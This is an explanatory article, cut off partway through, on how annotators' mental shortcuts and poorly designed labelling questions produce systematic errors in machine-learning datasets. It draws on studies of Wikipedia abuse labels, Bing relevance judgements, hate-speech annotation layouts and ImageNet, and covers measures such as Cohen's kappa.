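# How annotators' biases and unclear labelling criteria enter machine-learning datasets and models

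## How human judgements become training labels

Supervised machine learning builds a model from examples that already have answers, called labels. An email might be labelled "spam" or "not spam", and an X-ray "tumour" or "no tumour". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The people who assign labels are called annotators, and they may be crowdworkers paid per task, company employees or experts such as radiologists. Many work from guidelines (also called a codebook), which contain the written instructions and definitions for the task. Chatbots depend on the same kind of work, since their makers pay people to pick the better of two answers to a prompt.

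Annotators' random mistakes mostly average out in a large dataset. But when annotators err in the same direction, because they share a stereotype or follow guidelines that target the wrong thing, the model learns the error and repeats it on new cases. Researchers disagree about where these consistent errors come from, and so about what to fix.

### Random and systematic error

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelled data in education, uses "noise" for random variability in judgements of similar cases and reserves "bias" for error in a particular direction. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book of that name by two of its authors, illustrates the difference with two teams of shooters. One team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. The other team's shots land all over the target, but their average position is close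 to the bullseye. The average of the clustered shots stays low and to the left, however many shots the team fires.

Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that arise from mental shortcuts, are one reason annotators make the same mistakes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three such shortcuts in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974): people judge whether a thing belongs to a class by how typical of the class it looks, they judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind, and they estimate a number by adjusting from a value they have already seen. The shortcuts save effort and usually work, but they lead to "systematic and predictable errors". For example, annotators who treat swearing as the mark of an abusive comment will often be right, but they will all mislabel comments in which friends swear at each other in fun.

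Systematic error does not require a lapse of judgement, though. A bad definition produces it even when every annotator is careful.

### One comment, from concept to label

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a dataset and a classifier for judging whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages are abusive. They worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Their model is long obsolete, but annotation projects still follow much the same steps.

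Before annotators can label "abuse", someone has to turn it into a question. Wulczyn and colleagues asked, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They had tested several wordings on 1,000 comments and chosen the one that annotators agreed on most. This rule is sensible but risky, because people may agree more on a narrow question than on the one the site cares about. For example, the rule could favour a wording that everyone reads as "is there an insult in it?" over one that also covers veiled threats.

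Datasets can define the same label differently. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of a single model for many hate-speech datasets, describes a task that asks whether a tweet has a target. The task's guidelines count only individuals as targets, while other datasets also count groups. A model trained on the narrower labels will classify a slur against a whole nationality as having no target.

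Guidelines can also depart from the definition that users see. Perspective, Jigsaw's free service for scoring the "toxicity" of text, grew out of the collaboration with Wikimedia. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either half of this definition. A rude remark could therefore count as toxic even if it would drive nobody away, and the model learned a broader concept than the published one.

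Someone also has to choose which comments to label. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, only 0.9% were attacks, too few to train on. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added comments that users had written around the time moderators blocked them for personal attacks, of which 16.9% were attacks. About two thirds of the final 115,737 comments came from this second source. Kinds of abuse that moderators overlook were therefore less likely to enter the dataset.

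The 4,053 crowdworkers who did the labelling first had to pass a ten-question test. The researchers also dropped anyone who scored below 70% on the test questions, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. Such screening catches careless workers, but it doesn't catch a misreading that workers share with whoever wrote the test, or a stereotype common among the workers.

Each comment received at least ten answers, which Wulczyn and colleagues combined in two ways. A majority vote turns seven "attack" answers out of ten into the label "attack", while a soft label keeps the share, 0.7. Neither method corrects an error that most annotators made for the same reason.

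### The parts of a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing, where researchers have long treated an observed answer as a true value plus error. For annotation they split the error into three:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true value, or ground truth. The other terms represent the ways a label can differ from this value.

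- $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open which of the two can talk, and the problem is the same for every reader.
- $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency, which may come from strictness, ideology or missing knowledge. Someone without medical training may mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and do so again a month later.
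- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise. A tired or distracted person marks a claim true one day and false the next.

Because a label is yes or no, Chew and colleagues treat the total as a hidden propensity to answer correctly and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The same annotator tendency can therefore reduce accuracy by different amounts on different comments. Suppose the curve is the standard logistic one and a clear comment has a total of 2 for a neutral annotator. That annotator labels it correctly 88% of the time, and an annotator with a tendency of −1 does so 73% of the time, a difference of 15 percentage points. On a murky comment with a total of 0, the same two people are right 50% and 27% of the time, a difference of 23 points.

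Collecting more labels for a comment reduces momentary noise. It reduces the effect of annotators' tendencies only to the extent that they lean in opposite directions and cancel out. It does not reduce the effect of difficulty, because every annotator reads the same comment.

The formula has no separate term for a mistake that every annotator makes. If they all read a dialect as hostile, the error has to be included in $\beta_j$, where it looks like difficulty, or it doesn't appear in the model at all. Chew and colleagues tested two versions of the model on a dataset of paired sentences and found signs of every component. One version took the annotators' consensus as the true value, so a unanimous mistake would count as correct. The other gave each annotator a personal true value, for tasks where people can reasonably differ.

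### What training rewards

A model learns from labels by way of a loss function, a formula that scores its errors and that training pushes as low as possible. Wulczyn and colleagues used cross-entropy, a standard choice for classification:

$$H(y,\hat{y}) = -\sum_i y_i \log \hat{y}_i$$

The sum runs over the possible answers, $y$ is the label, and $\hat{y}$ holds the probabilities the model assigns. For a comment with the plain label "attack", every term except the one for "attack" is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "attack".

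Now suppose the comment is a friendly joke, so the label "attack" is wrong. A model that gives "attack" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11. A model that correctly gives it a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30, more than twenty times as much. Cross-entropy rewards a model for reproducing the labels even when they are wrong, because the true value $\mu_j$ does not appear in the formula.

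Random and systematic labelling errors affect a model differently. If annotators mislabel one in ten harmless jokes as attacks at random, the model minimises its loss over many jokes by predicting "attack" with probability 0.1, so it still classes jokes as harmless. If they mislabel eight in ten jokes written in a particular dialect, and the model can recognise the dialect from the text, it minimises its loss on those jokes by predicting 0.8, so it classes them as attacks.

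Testing often misses errors that annotators share. Wulczyn and colleagues tested their classifier against labels from the same crowd that labelled its training data, and found it as good as the pooled judgements of three annotators. This test fairly measures how well the model can stand in for the crowd, but shared errors don't lower the score. The researchers asked "who defines the truth for the property in question?" and noted that the crowd's idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

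A finished model can also pass its errors on to new datasets and models. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that researchers had used its scores to label new datasets, to filter the training text for language models, and then to evaluate those same models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but the datasets that contain its scores will remain after that.

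### Measuring agreement

Annotation teams rarely have the true value to check against (if they had it, they would not need annotators), so they check the annotators against each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same label. It flatters them when one answer is rare. Suppose two annotators judge 100 comments:

| | B says abusive | B says not abusive |
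|---|---|---|
| **A says abusive** | 5 | 5 |
| **A says not abusive** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 comments, a raw agreement of 0.90. But each calls only 10 comments in 100 abusive, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would agree often too. Both would say yes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would say no with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone yields 0.82. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

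$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low figure reflects something real: of the 15 comments that at least one annotator called abusive, they agreed on 5. Had abusive and harmless comments been equally common, with 45 joint yeses, 45 joint noes and the same even split of the other 10, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

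Wulczyn and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 and described it as in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement measure related to kappa that handles many annotators. Researchers have not settled whether such a score is good enough, and Thomas and colleagues report that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Why agreement is not validity

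Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so even a kappa of 1 would not show that their labels are valid, meaning that they capture the concept they are supposed to measure. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a team that defines student engagement as raising hands. Its annotators can agree almost perfectly, but the resulting model misses every student who is quietly absorbed in the lesson.

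*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes annotation as a four-stage measurement process, drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. A team defines the concept, turns the definition into an instrument such as a set of guidelines, applies the instrument to the data, and then checks the results for reliability (whether repeating the measurement would give the same result) and validity. Most of the interviewees calculated agreement between annotators. Several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

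Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources. The comment examples here are illustrations.

| Source | What went wrong | In the comment task | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired worker flags anything with a swear word | Retrain, give feedback or remove the annotator |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | The guidelines omit insults to public figures | Improve the instructions or the categories |
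| Impossibility | The data do not settle the answer | The reply "Typical." arrives without its thread | Reprocess or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or beliefs | People differ on whether mocking a religion is abuse | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity | The annotator is not the kind of person the team wanted to hear from | A worker pastes in a chatbot's verdicts | Remove the annotator |

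The five causes of disagreement can look identical in a spreadsheet of labels, and mistaking one for another can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when disagreement on that scale was more probably due to unclear instructions or unanswerable items. Asking the same person to label the same item again some weeks later helps to tell the causes apart. Someone who contradicts their own earlier answer is probably making random errors, while someone who repeats it and still differs from colleagues may see the matter differently. Teams hardly ever run this check. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report it. It is also easy to add an "impossible to say" option, which separates gaps in the data from gaps in the instructions.

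The scheme helps diagnose problems but does not estimate how often each source causes them. Labelling problems also do not always lower agreement. If every annotator flags comments by keyword, that counts as an error under Harvey and colleagues' definition, yet it raises agreement. The table's remedy for subjectivity is also open to dispute, since clearer instructions help only if the team is entitled to impose one interpretation.

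### Four views of where the fault lies

Some researchers focus first on the annotators, whose mental shortcuts and stereotypes bias labels in a consistent direction. Others argue that the problem is the question, because criteria that are vague or measure the wrong thing will lead even careful people to the wrong labels. Researchers who study disagreement object to requiring one right answer, and would keep the range of opinions that a majority vote discards. Still others focus on the training objective and on class imbalance, the scarcity of some answers or groups in the data, which they think largely determine how much label errors affect the model.

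## The view that the fault lies in annotators' mental shortcuts

Researchers have usually blamed bad crowdsourced labels on cheats who click at random to earn more, people who lack the skill for the task, and the occasional saboteur. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) added cognitive bias, which also affects honest and capable workers. Annotators often judge unclear cases quickly (Eickhoff's workers earned three US cents per label), so the errors Tversky and Kahneman described should appear in their labels.

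In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a short review, Gautam and Srinath (2024) consider bias from informed, well-meaning annotators more worrying than errors due to laziness or distraction. They doubt that qualification tests and incentives are enough to remove it. Researchers who blame mental shortcuts mostly want to redesign the task, since any replacement annotators would take the same shortcuts.

### How a shortcut changes a label

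*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a crowdworker who decides whether products in an online shop are relevant to the search "paella pan". Several mental shortcuts can produce a wrong label even in this simple task.

Anchoring happens when the first value or suggestion a person sees pulls a later judgement towards it. Suppose the worker scores relevance from 0 to 100 and gives a paella pan 95. For the next product, an ordinary frying pan, the worker starts from 95, moves down for each difference and stops too soon, so the frying pan gets 60 when it would have got 40 on its own. A label suggested by a machine can also act as an anchor.

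The order of the items can also push a worker to label an item differently from those before it. After a run of garden tools, even a saucepan looks like a good match, which psychologists call a contrast effect. A worker who has just marked four products as relevant may feel that an irrelevant one is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. The term "order effects" covers all such influences of one item on the next.

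Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. An annotator who wrongly thinks paella pans are deep will check the photos for depth and reject the real ones, which are shallow. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge by what comes easily to mind. Most people remember paella in Spanish settings, so they may accept a milk pan because its maker is Spanish.

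Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means stopping at an answer that is good enough. For example, a worker who reads only the titles will accept a paella cookbook.

### Experiments that provoke the biases

Eickhoff asked crowdworkers whether web pages, news stories and biomedical articles were relevant to a search topic. Experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already labelled these documents. With a plain interface, the workers matched the experts' labels about 80% of the time. Eickhoff then changed the interface to provoke one bias at a time.

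In the anchoring test, workers first judged a document's relevance from its age, its length and a random number with the official-sounding name "k-Index", which together reveal almost nothing about relevance. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. Their first answers matched the experts' 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Their final answers matched 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. When Eickhoff reversed the stages and showed the text first, accuracy did not fall, so the loss came from workers sticking to an early guess, not from the two-step format.

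The bandwagon effect is the tendency to follow a group's opinion over one's own. Eickhoff showed workers invented counts of how many of ten earlier judges had called a document relevant. The higher the count, the more often workers called the document relevant. Genuine counts also lowered accuracy, from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers copied early mistakes.

The decoy effect makes an option look better beside a similar but clearly worse one. Workers in Eickhoff's study ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They ranked one irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the other irrelevant document was unrelated to it, and 35% of the time when the other was a worse version of it.

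He also tested the ambiguity effect, a reluctance to choose options with missing information. Workers called 59% of documents relevant when the page gave the age, length and k-Index, but only 44% when it listed them as "unknown".

To measure the damage to a trained system, Eickhoff collected labels for 4,500 topic-document pairs under each interface and used them to train programs that rank search results. The table gives the results for one of these programs. The ranking scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

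| Source of the labels | Match with experts | Ranking score, web | Ranking score, news | Ranking score, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Crowd, plain interface | 79% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Crowd, decoy | 71% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Crowd, ambiguity | 70% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Crowd, bandwagon | 69% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Crowd, anchoring | 63% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
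| None (fixed formula) | – | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The last row shows an older method that scores documents by their matching words and needs no training. A program trained on anchored labels did worse than this method in all three collections, so using those labels gave worse results than using none.

However, few real projects ask annotators to judge a document before showing it to them. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, point out that Eickhoff manipulated the interfaces to bring the biases out, so his results must be extreme cases. The test with genuine vote counts, which is closer to ordinary practice, showed a much smaller loss.

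### The same biases in routine work

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues at Microsoft looked for biases in labels that the company's search engine, Bing, had collected in the normal course of business. For most of their analyses they used judges who were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour, and so had little reason to rush. The judges scored web pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", and saw pages and queries in random order.

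Anchoring appeared in a set of more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. Sessions that began with "bad" contained 9% more "bad" labels afterwards than usual, and sessions that began with "perfect" contained 47% more "perfect" labels. The second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, and the likelihood of a match then fell to a stable level some time after the tenth label. It would not have fallen this way if the cause were that some judges saw better pages than others.

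Judges also favoured familiar websites, scoring a site about half a point higher, on a scale converted to 100 points, each time they saw it again. Scores rose by about one point per hour of work while judges spent progressively less time on each page, which suggests that tired judges assumed a page was adequate instead of checking.

In another test, 1,000 novices compared two otherwise identical pages of search results, one of which had a glaring green background. The green page was preferred by 32% when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Experienced judges who compared ordinary pages favoured the left by only about 2%.

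Most of these effects are small compared with the differences between judges. Even after allowing for time in the session, a judge at the upper quartile scored pages 13 points higher than one at the lower quartile. Small biases still matter for Bing, because new versions of the search engine usually differ from old ones by a few points at most. They probably matter less in a training set where the right answers are far apart.

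Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for order effects with a regression that predicts each label partly from the one before it:

$$Y_{i,t} = a + b\,Y_{i,t-1} + c\,G_t + \eta$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $t$, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same annotator's previous label, $G_t$ is the expert answer and $\eta$ is random noise. If annotators judged each item independently of their previous label, $b$ would be zero. Anchoring makes it positive, while a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy makes it negative.

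The sign of $b$ depended on the task. When workers decided which of two events in a text came first, $b$ was −0.57 among those who were reasonably accurate. This task had two possible answers, so the researchers used logistic regression, in which $b$ is a change in the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an answer were therefore about 43% lower when the previous answer was the same than when it was the other one. When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, $b$ was positive, but only 0.03 among the reasonably accurate workers. For ratings of emotion in news headlines, the reasonably accurate workers showed no significant effect.

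The translation scores also show why extra annotators may not help. With one worker per sentence, a translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than a translation that followed a bad one. Averaging fifteen workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all fifteen saw the sentences in the same order. A team can't correct for order effects with a standard adjustment, since they can run in either direction.

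Jacob Beck has since run similar tests on hate speech. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation at LMU Munich, treats labelling as similar to answering a survey, where the order and layout of questions are known to affect answers. In one experiment, Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators who answered the hate-speech question first found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets, compared with 39.3% for those who answered it second and 41.3% for those who saw both questions on one screen. A second study found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on.

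There is no agreed set of correct labels for hate speech, so these studies cannot establish which order gives better labels. They do show that two teams using the same tweets and definitions could produce noticeably different datasets because their annotation screens were laid out differently.

### Annotators with strong opinions

To study confirmation bias, researchers need a task in which a worker's own opinion should make no difference. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018), in *LimitBias!*, designed one in which workers label the wording of statements on controversial topics as "biased" or "neutral". The instructions explain the difference with examples, so a worker who follows them can label a statement biased and still agree with it. Each topic has two statements on each side. Afterwards the workers say how strongly they agree with each topic's main claim, such as that abortion should be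 legal.

The researchers expected people to overlook slanted wording when they shared the view behind it. An opponent of abortion, for instance, would be more likely to label as neutral a sentence that calls abortion murder. The full study, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), found that workers with strong opinions did tend to give biased labels. It also tested reminders and nudges to set those opinions aside, and reported that such measures can reduce the bias.

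### When annotators write the examples

In some projects annotators write the examples as well as the answers, which gives them more opportunities to take shortcuts. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions had to be hard, and readers had to need both the question and the passage to answer them. The workers wrote 1,225 questions while software logged their keystrokes and the time they took.

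Malaviya and colleagues then looked for traces that a shortcut might leave:

| Shortcut | Possible traces |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | Little time spent, short questions, few keystrokes |
| Availability | The right answer is the first option written, or comes from the first or last sentence of the passage |
| Representativeness (going by resemblance) | The writer reuses wording from earlier questions, or copies it from the passage |

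They averaged each trace over all of a worker's questions and also combined the traces into a single score.

To check whether the traces were related to shortcuts, they gave the workers cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the 59 workers who had written at least five questions, 49 took the tests. The traces correlated moderately with the test results, and the combined score correlated most strongly. These correlations somewhat overstate the link, because the researchers had tried several ways of measuring most traces and kept the measures that correlated best.

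Malaviya and colleagues then tested whether heavy shortcut users wrote easier questions. They used deliberately limited models. One was not given the passage, one was not given the question, one was given only the first and last sentences of the passage, and one only compared words. With four options, guessing would get 25% right, but these models got between 42% and 59%. They did best on questions by the heaviest shortcut users. The pattern was clearest for the availability and representativeness traces and weak for satisficing. It held for most traces in a second set of 1,982 questions from other sources.

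A manual reading of the questions supported the same conclusion. Annotators who relied heavily on shortcuts wrote more questions with no valid answer and more that a reader could solve by matching words. The other annotators' questions more often required the reader to combine several sentences.

Finally, the researchers trained a model on questions from the third of workers who used shortcuts most, and tested it on the other workers' questions. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. When workers were ranked by the combined score, accuracy was 83.4% after training on the heavy users' questions and 86.9% after training on the random group's. Across the seven measures of shortcut use, training on the heavy users' questions lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for six and raised it negligibly for the seventh.

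The drop may be only partly due to worse training data. A model trained on the heavy users' questions was tested on other people's questions, which were harder, while the comparison model was tested on a mixture that included easy ones. Giving both models the same test would have shown how much of the drop came from the training data.

They also looked for conditions that led workers to take shortcuts and found none. Neither longer passages nor the number of questions a worker had already written made much difference. In this task at least, shortcuts seem to be more a habit of particular workers than a result of fatigue.

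### Remedies and the evidence for them

Draws, Rieger and colleagues offer a checklist of twelve questions for teams to ask before they collect labels, adapted from one that Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. Some questions cover the biases described above, such as whether annotators can see other people's verdicts. Others cover whether annotators might favour items they like, overrate their own skill, or have a financial reason to prefer one answer.

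The researchers tried the checklist on their own project, in which crowdworkers rated the stance of search results on debated topics, from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. It led them to suspect three biases, so they ran a pilot with 109 workers and two topics. Workers' opinions correlated with their ratings (0.27), which suggested confirmation bias. Each worker's first rating correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which suggested anchoring. The researchers found no sign of the third bias, a halo effect from prior knowledge. Agreement between workers was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

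For the main study, the researchers removed the ambiguous search results and hired workers with better records. Alpha rose to 0.79, and both correlations fell close to zero. This large improvement is hard to credit to the checklist because the researchers changed the items and the workers together, and leaving out ambiguous items avoids the hard cases without making anyone better at judging them. The initial evidence for anchoring was also weak, since a worker who is generous throughout will give high first and later ratings without any anchor. The checklist's clearest use may be to prompt researchers to consider cognitive biases. When the same researchers reviewed 27 crowdsourcing papers, they could not rule out anchoring in 81% of them, yet only eight discussed cognitive biases at all.

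Randomising the order separately for each annotator takes little effort, and there is a strong argument for it. If fifteen people see a translation after fifteen different sentences, the order effects differ in direction and largely average out. Mathur and colleagues recommended this without testing it, but anchoring persisted in Bing's data even though the order was random. Randomising keeps the error from affecting the same items every time, but it doesn't help a dataset with only one label per item.

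Eickhoff's experiment directly supports blind labelling, or hiding other people's verdicts from annotators, who were 80% accurate when labelling blind and 76% accurate when they could see the verdicts. The ambiguity results also suggest leaving out a field if it will often be empty. For side-by-side comparisons, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues recommend showing each option equally often on the left, so that a preference for that side helps both options equally.

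Effort tracking means recording time, keystrokes and repeated wording to spot annotators who rely heavily on shortcuts. Malaviya and colleagues showed that such records help predict which questions will be too easy. They did not show that acting on these records produces a better model, and they describe how to do so as an open question. Paying or dismissing annotators based on typing speed would also encourage them to type more without thinking more.

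### Whether the shortcuts are real, and whether they do harm

A fair objection is that none of these studies directly observed an annotator taking a shortcut. Malaviya and colleagues admit that they cannot establish that a given annotator used one. An annotator who types little may have thought hard first, and one who repeats a phrase may have found that it works. The original reflection tests also partly measure arithmetic skill, so the researchers added a verbal version.

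Eickhoff's experiments are less open to this objection. He changed one feature of the page and the labels changed, whatever the workers were thinking. A team that wants better labels can hide the vote counts without knowing exactly why they mislead people. The explanation matters more when different causes call for different remedies. Telling workers in the event-ordering task that the answers need not balance might help if they were committing the gambler's fallacy, but it would do little about a contrast effect.

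The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier have also argued that simple shortcuts can be as accurate as careful weighing when information is uncertain. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) found a case in which bias helped. They analysed 200 American crowdworkers' ratings of 180 statements by US and Australian politicians. The workers generally rated statements as truer than professional fact-checkers had, and tended to do so most for statements that suited their own politics. Their wariness of the other side therefore made their ratings of its statements more accurate.

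That was luck, though, because one error offset another. Nobody can overrate a completely true statement, so if all the statements had been true, the same wariness could only have made the ratings less accurate.

Even a shortcut that gives the right answer every time can spoil a dataset. A single reading question whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage is fine, but if most of the questions are like that, a model can score well in training without learning to use the rest of the passage.

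## The view that the fault lies in the question annotators are asked

Malaviya and colleagues counted repeated wording as a sign that a question writer was taking shortcuts. But writers may repeat a phrase because they saw it in the instructions. Researchers who blame the question focus on cases like this, in which conscientious annotators do what the project asked and still produce biased data. Replacing the annotators would change little, because the new ones would get the same examples and definitions. The bias can come from the sample answers, the screen layout, the list of categories, or the choice of what to label.

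### Examples that annotators imitate

When annotators write questions, their instructions usually include a few samples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 benchmarks (shared test sets for comparing models) and identified the most common word pattern in each set of samples. The Quoref benchmark tests whether a model can work out whom or what a word refers to. In its instructions, 36% of the samples asked for a name, in forms such as "What is the name of". Crowdworkers used this pattern in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. Across the 14 benchmarks, the most common pattern appeared in an average of 73% of the samples and about 61% of the collected data.

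These figures do not prove that annotators imitated the samples. In four of the benchmarks the pattern is just "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and anyone who writes questions about the length of events will often begin with "how long" anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the samples.

| Task | Pattern | With samples | Without samples |
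|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| What a word refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

Ten students is a very small group, but the differences are large. They also suggest that more than half of the "how long" questions would have appeared anyway.

The researchers next trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. Across six benchmarks, a small language model averaged 52.6 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 44.0 on those without it. A larger version of the model scored 54.5 and 50.0. The worst case was DROP, a benchmark of numerical questions about texts such as reports of American football games, where a specialised model's score fell from 76 to 32.

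When the models were trained on all the questions, the gap narrowed to about five points for the small model and one and a half for the large one, and on DROP it disappeared. Models can evidently learn the wider task if the training data are varied enough. All of these models are now obsolete, and since the larger one was less affected, today's models may be less affected still. But even with a better model, if most of the questions in a test follow one pattern, the score mainly measures performance on that pattern.

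Giving annotators more samples does not seem to be enough. In five benchmarks, which had relatively many samples, crowdworkers used the pattern even more often than the instructions did. Parmar and colleagues recommend building a varied pool of questions during the project and showing each annotator a different random selection from it.

### Wording and screen layout

Beck's experiments on hate speech showed that the order of two questions can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues, including Beck, then tested whether such changes affect models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five versions of a labelling task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each tweet received three labels per version.

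| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

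Annotators who used version D found a quarter more hate speech than those who used version A. Some annotators using version A may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the boxes together may also have led them to distinguish more sharply between the categories. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and regretted not testing a sixth version with the boxes in the opposite order. In versions D and E, annotators applied each label less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired of seeing the same tweets.

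The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model then commonly used for this task. They tested all five models on the combined labels from every version and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language.

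These differences are modest. If each layout had taught its model a distinct definition of hate speech, the model should have done best on test labels from the same layout, but it did not. The layout clearly changed how many tweets annotators labelled as hateful, but its effect on what the models learned was less clear. The majority labels for hate speech from any two versions also agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60). But the researchers ran each version only once, so nobody knows how closely two runs of the same version would have agreed.

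Kern and colleagues found no screen layout clearly better than the rest, and suggest using several within a project so that one layout's bias does not affect all the data. They also want teams to publish their screen designs along with the labels.

### Categories that do not fit the data

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories, and for over a decade researchers have used it to measure progress in image recognition. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) traced many of the dataset's errors to the question its creators asked annotators.

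The creators took the category names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and entered them into search engines. A photo that came up for "whippet" had that proposed label before any annotator saw it. Crowdworkers then selected the photos that contained a whippet from a grid. Nobody asked them what a photo mainly showed, and they did not know what the other 999 categories were.

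ImageNet's annotators had to say whether an image showed a given category, such as a whippet. This made the work manageable, since no crowdworker can keep 1,000 categories in mind, but the question is leading. A person who knows little about dogs will say yes to many animals that resemble a whippet, and ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier alone.

To measure the effect, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 photos and asked annotators the same yes-or-no question about several possible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the photos, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. They often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when a photo seemed to show only one object. When a new group of annotators saw the most likely labels side by side and chose between them, they picked far fewer. Both groups were untrained crowdworkers, so this is strong evidence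 that the question caused much of the confusion.

ImageNet also allows only one label per photo. More than a fifth of the photos in the study contained objects from at least two categories, and in nearly a third of those, most annotators thought the official label didn't name the main object. For example, a photo labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may mostly show a military uniform. Some categories can't be told apart at all, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

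#### What models learned from the labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photos on which researchers usually test their models. They had six models suggest labels for each photo and kept the official label wherever all the models agreed with it. They showed each of the remaining photos, about 25,000, to five annotators, with up to eight suggested labels at a time.

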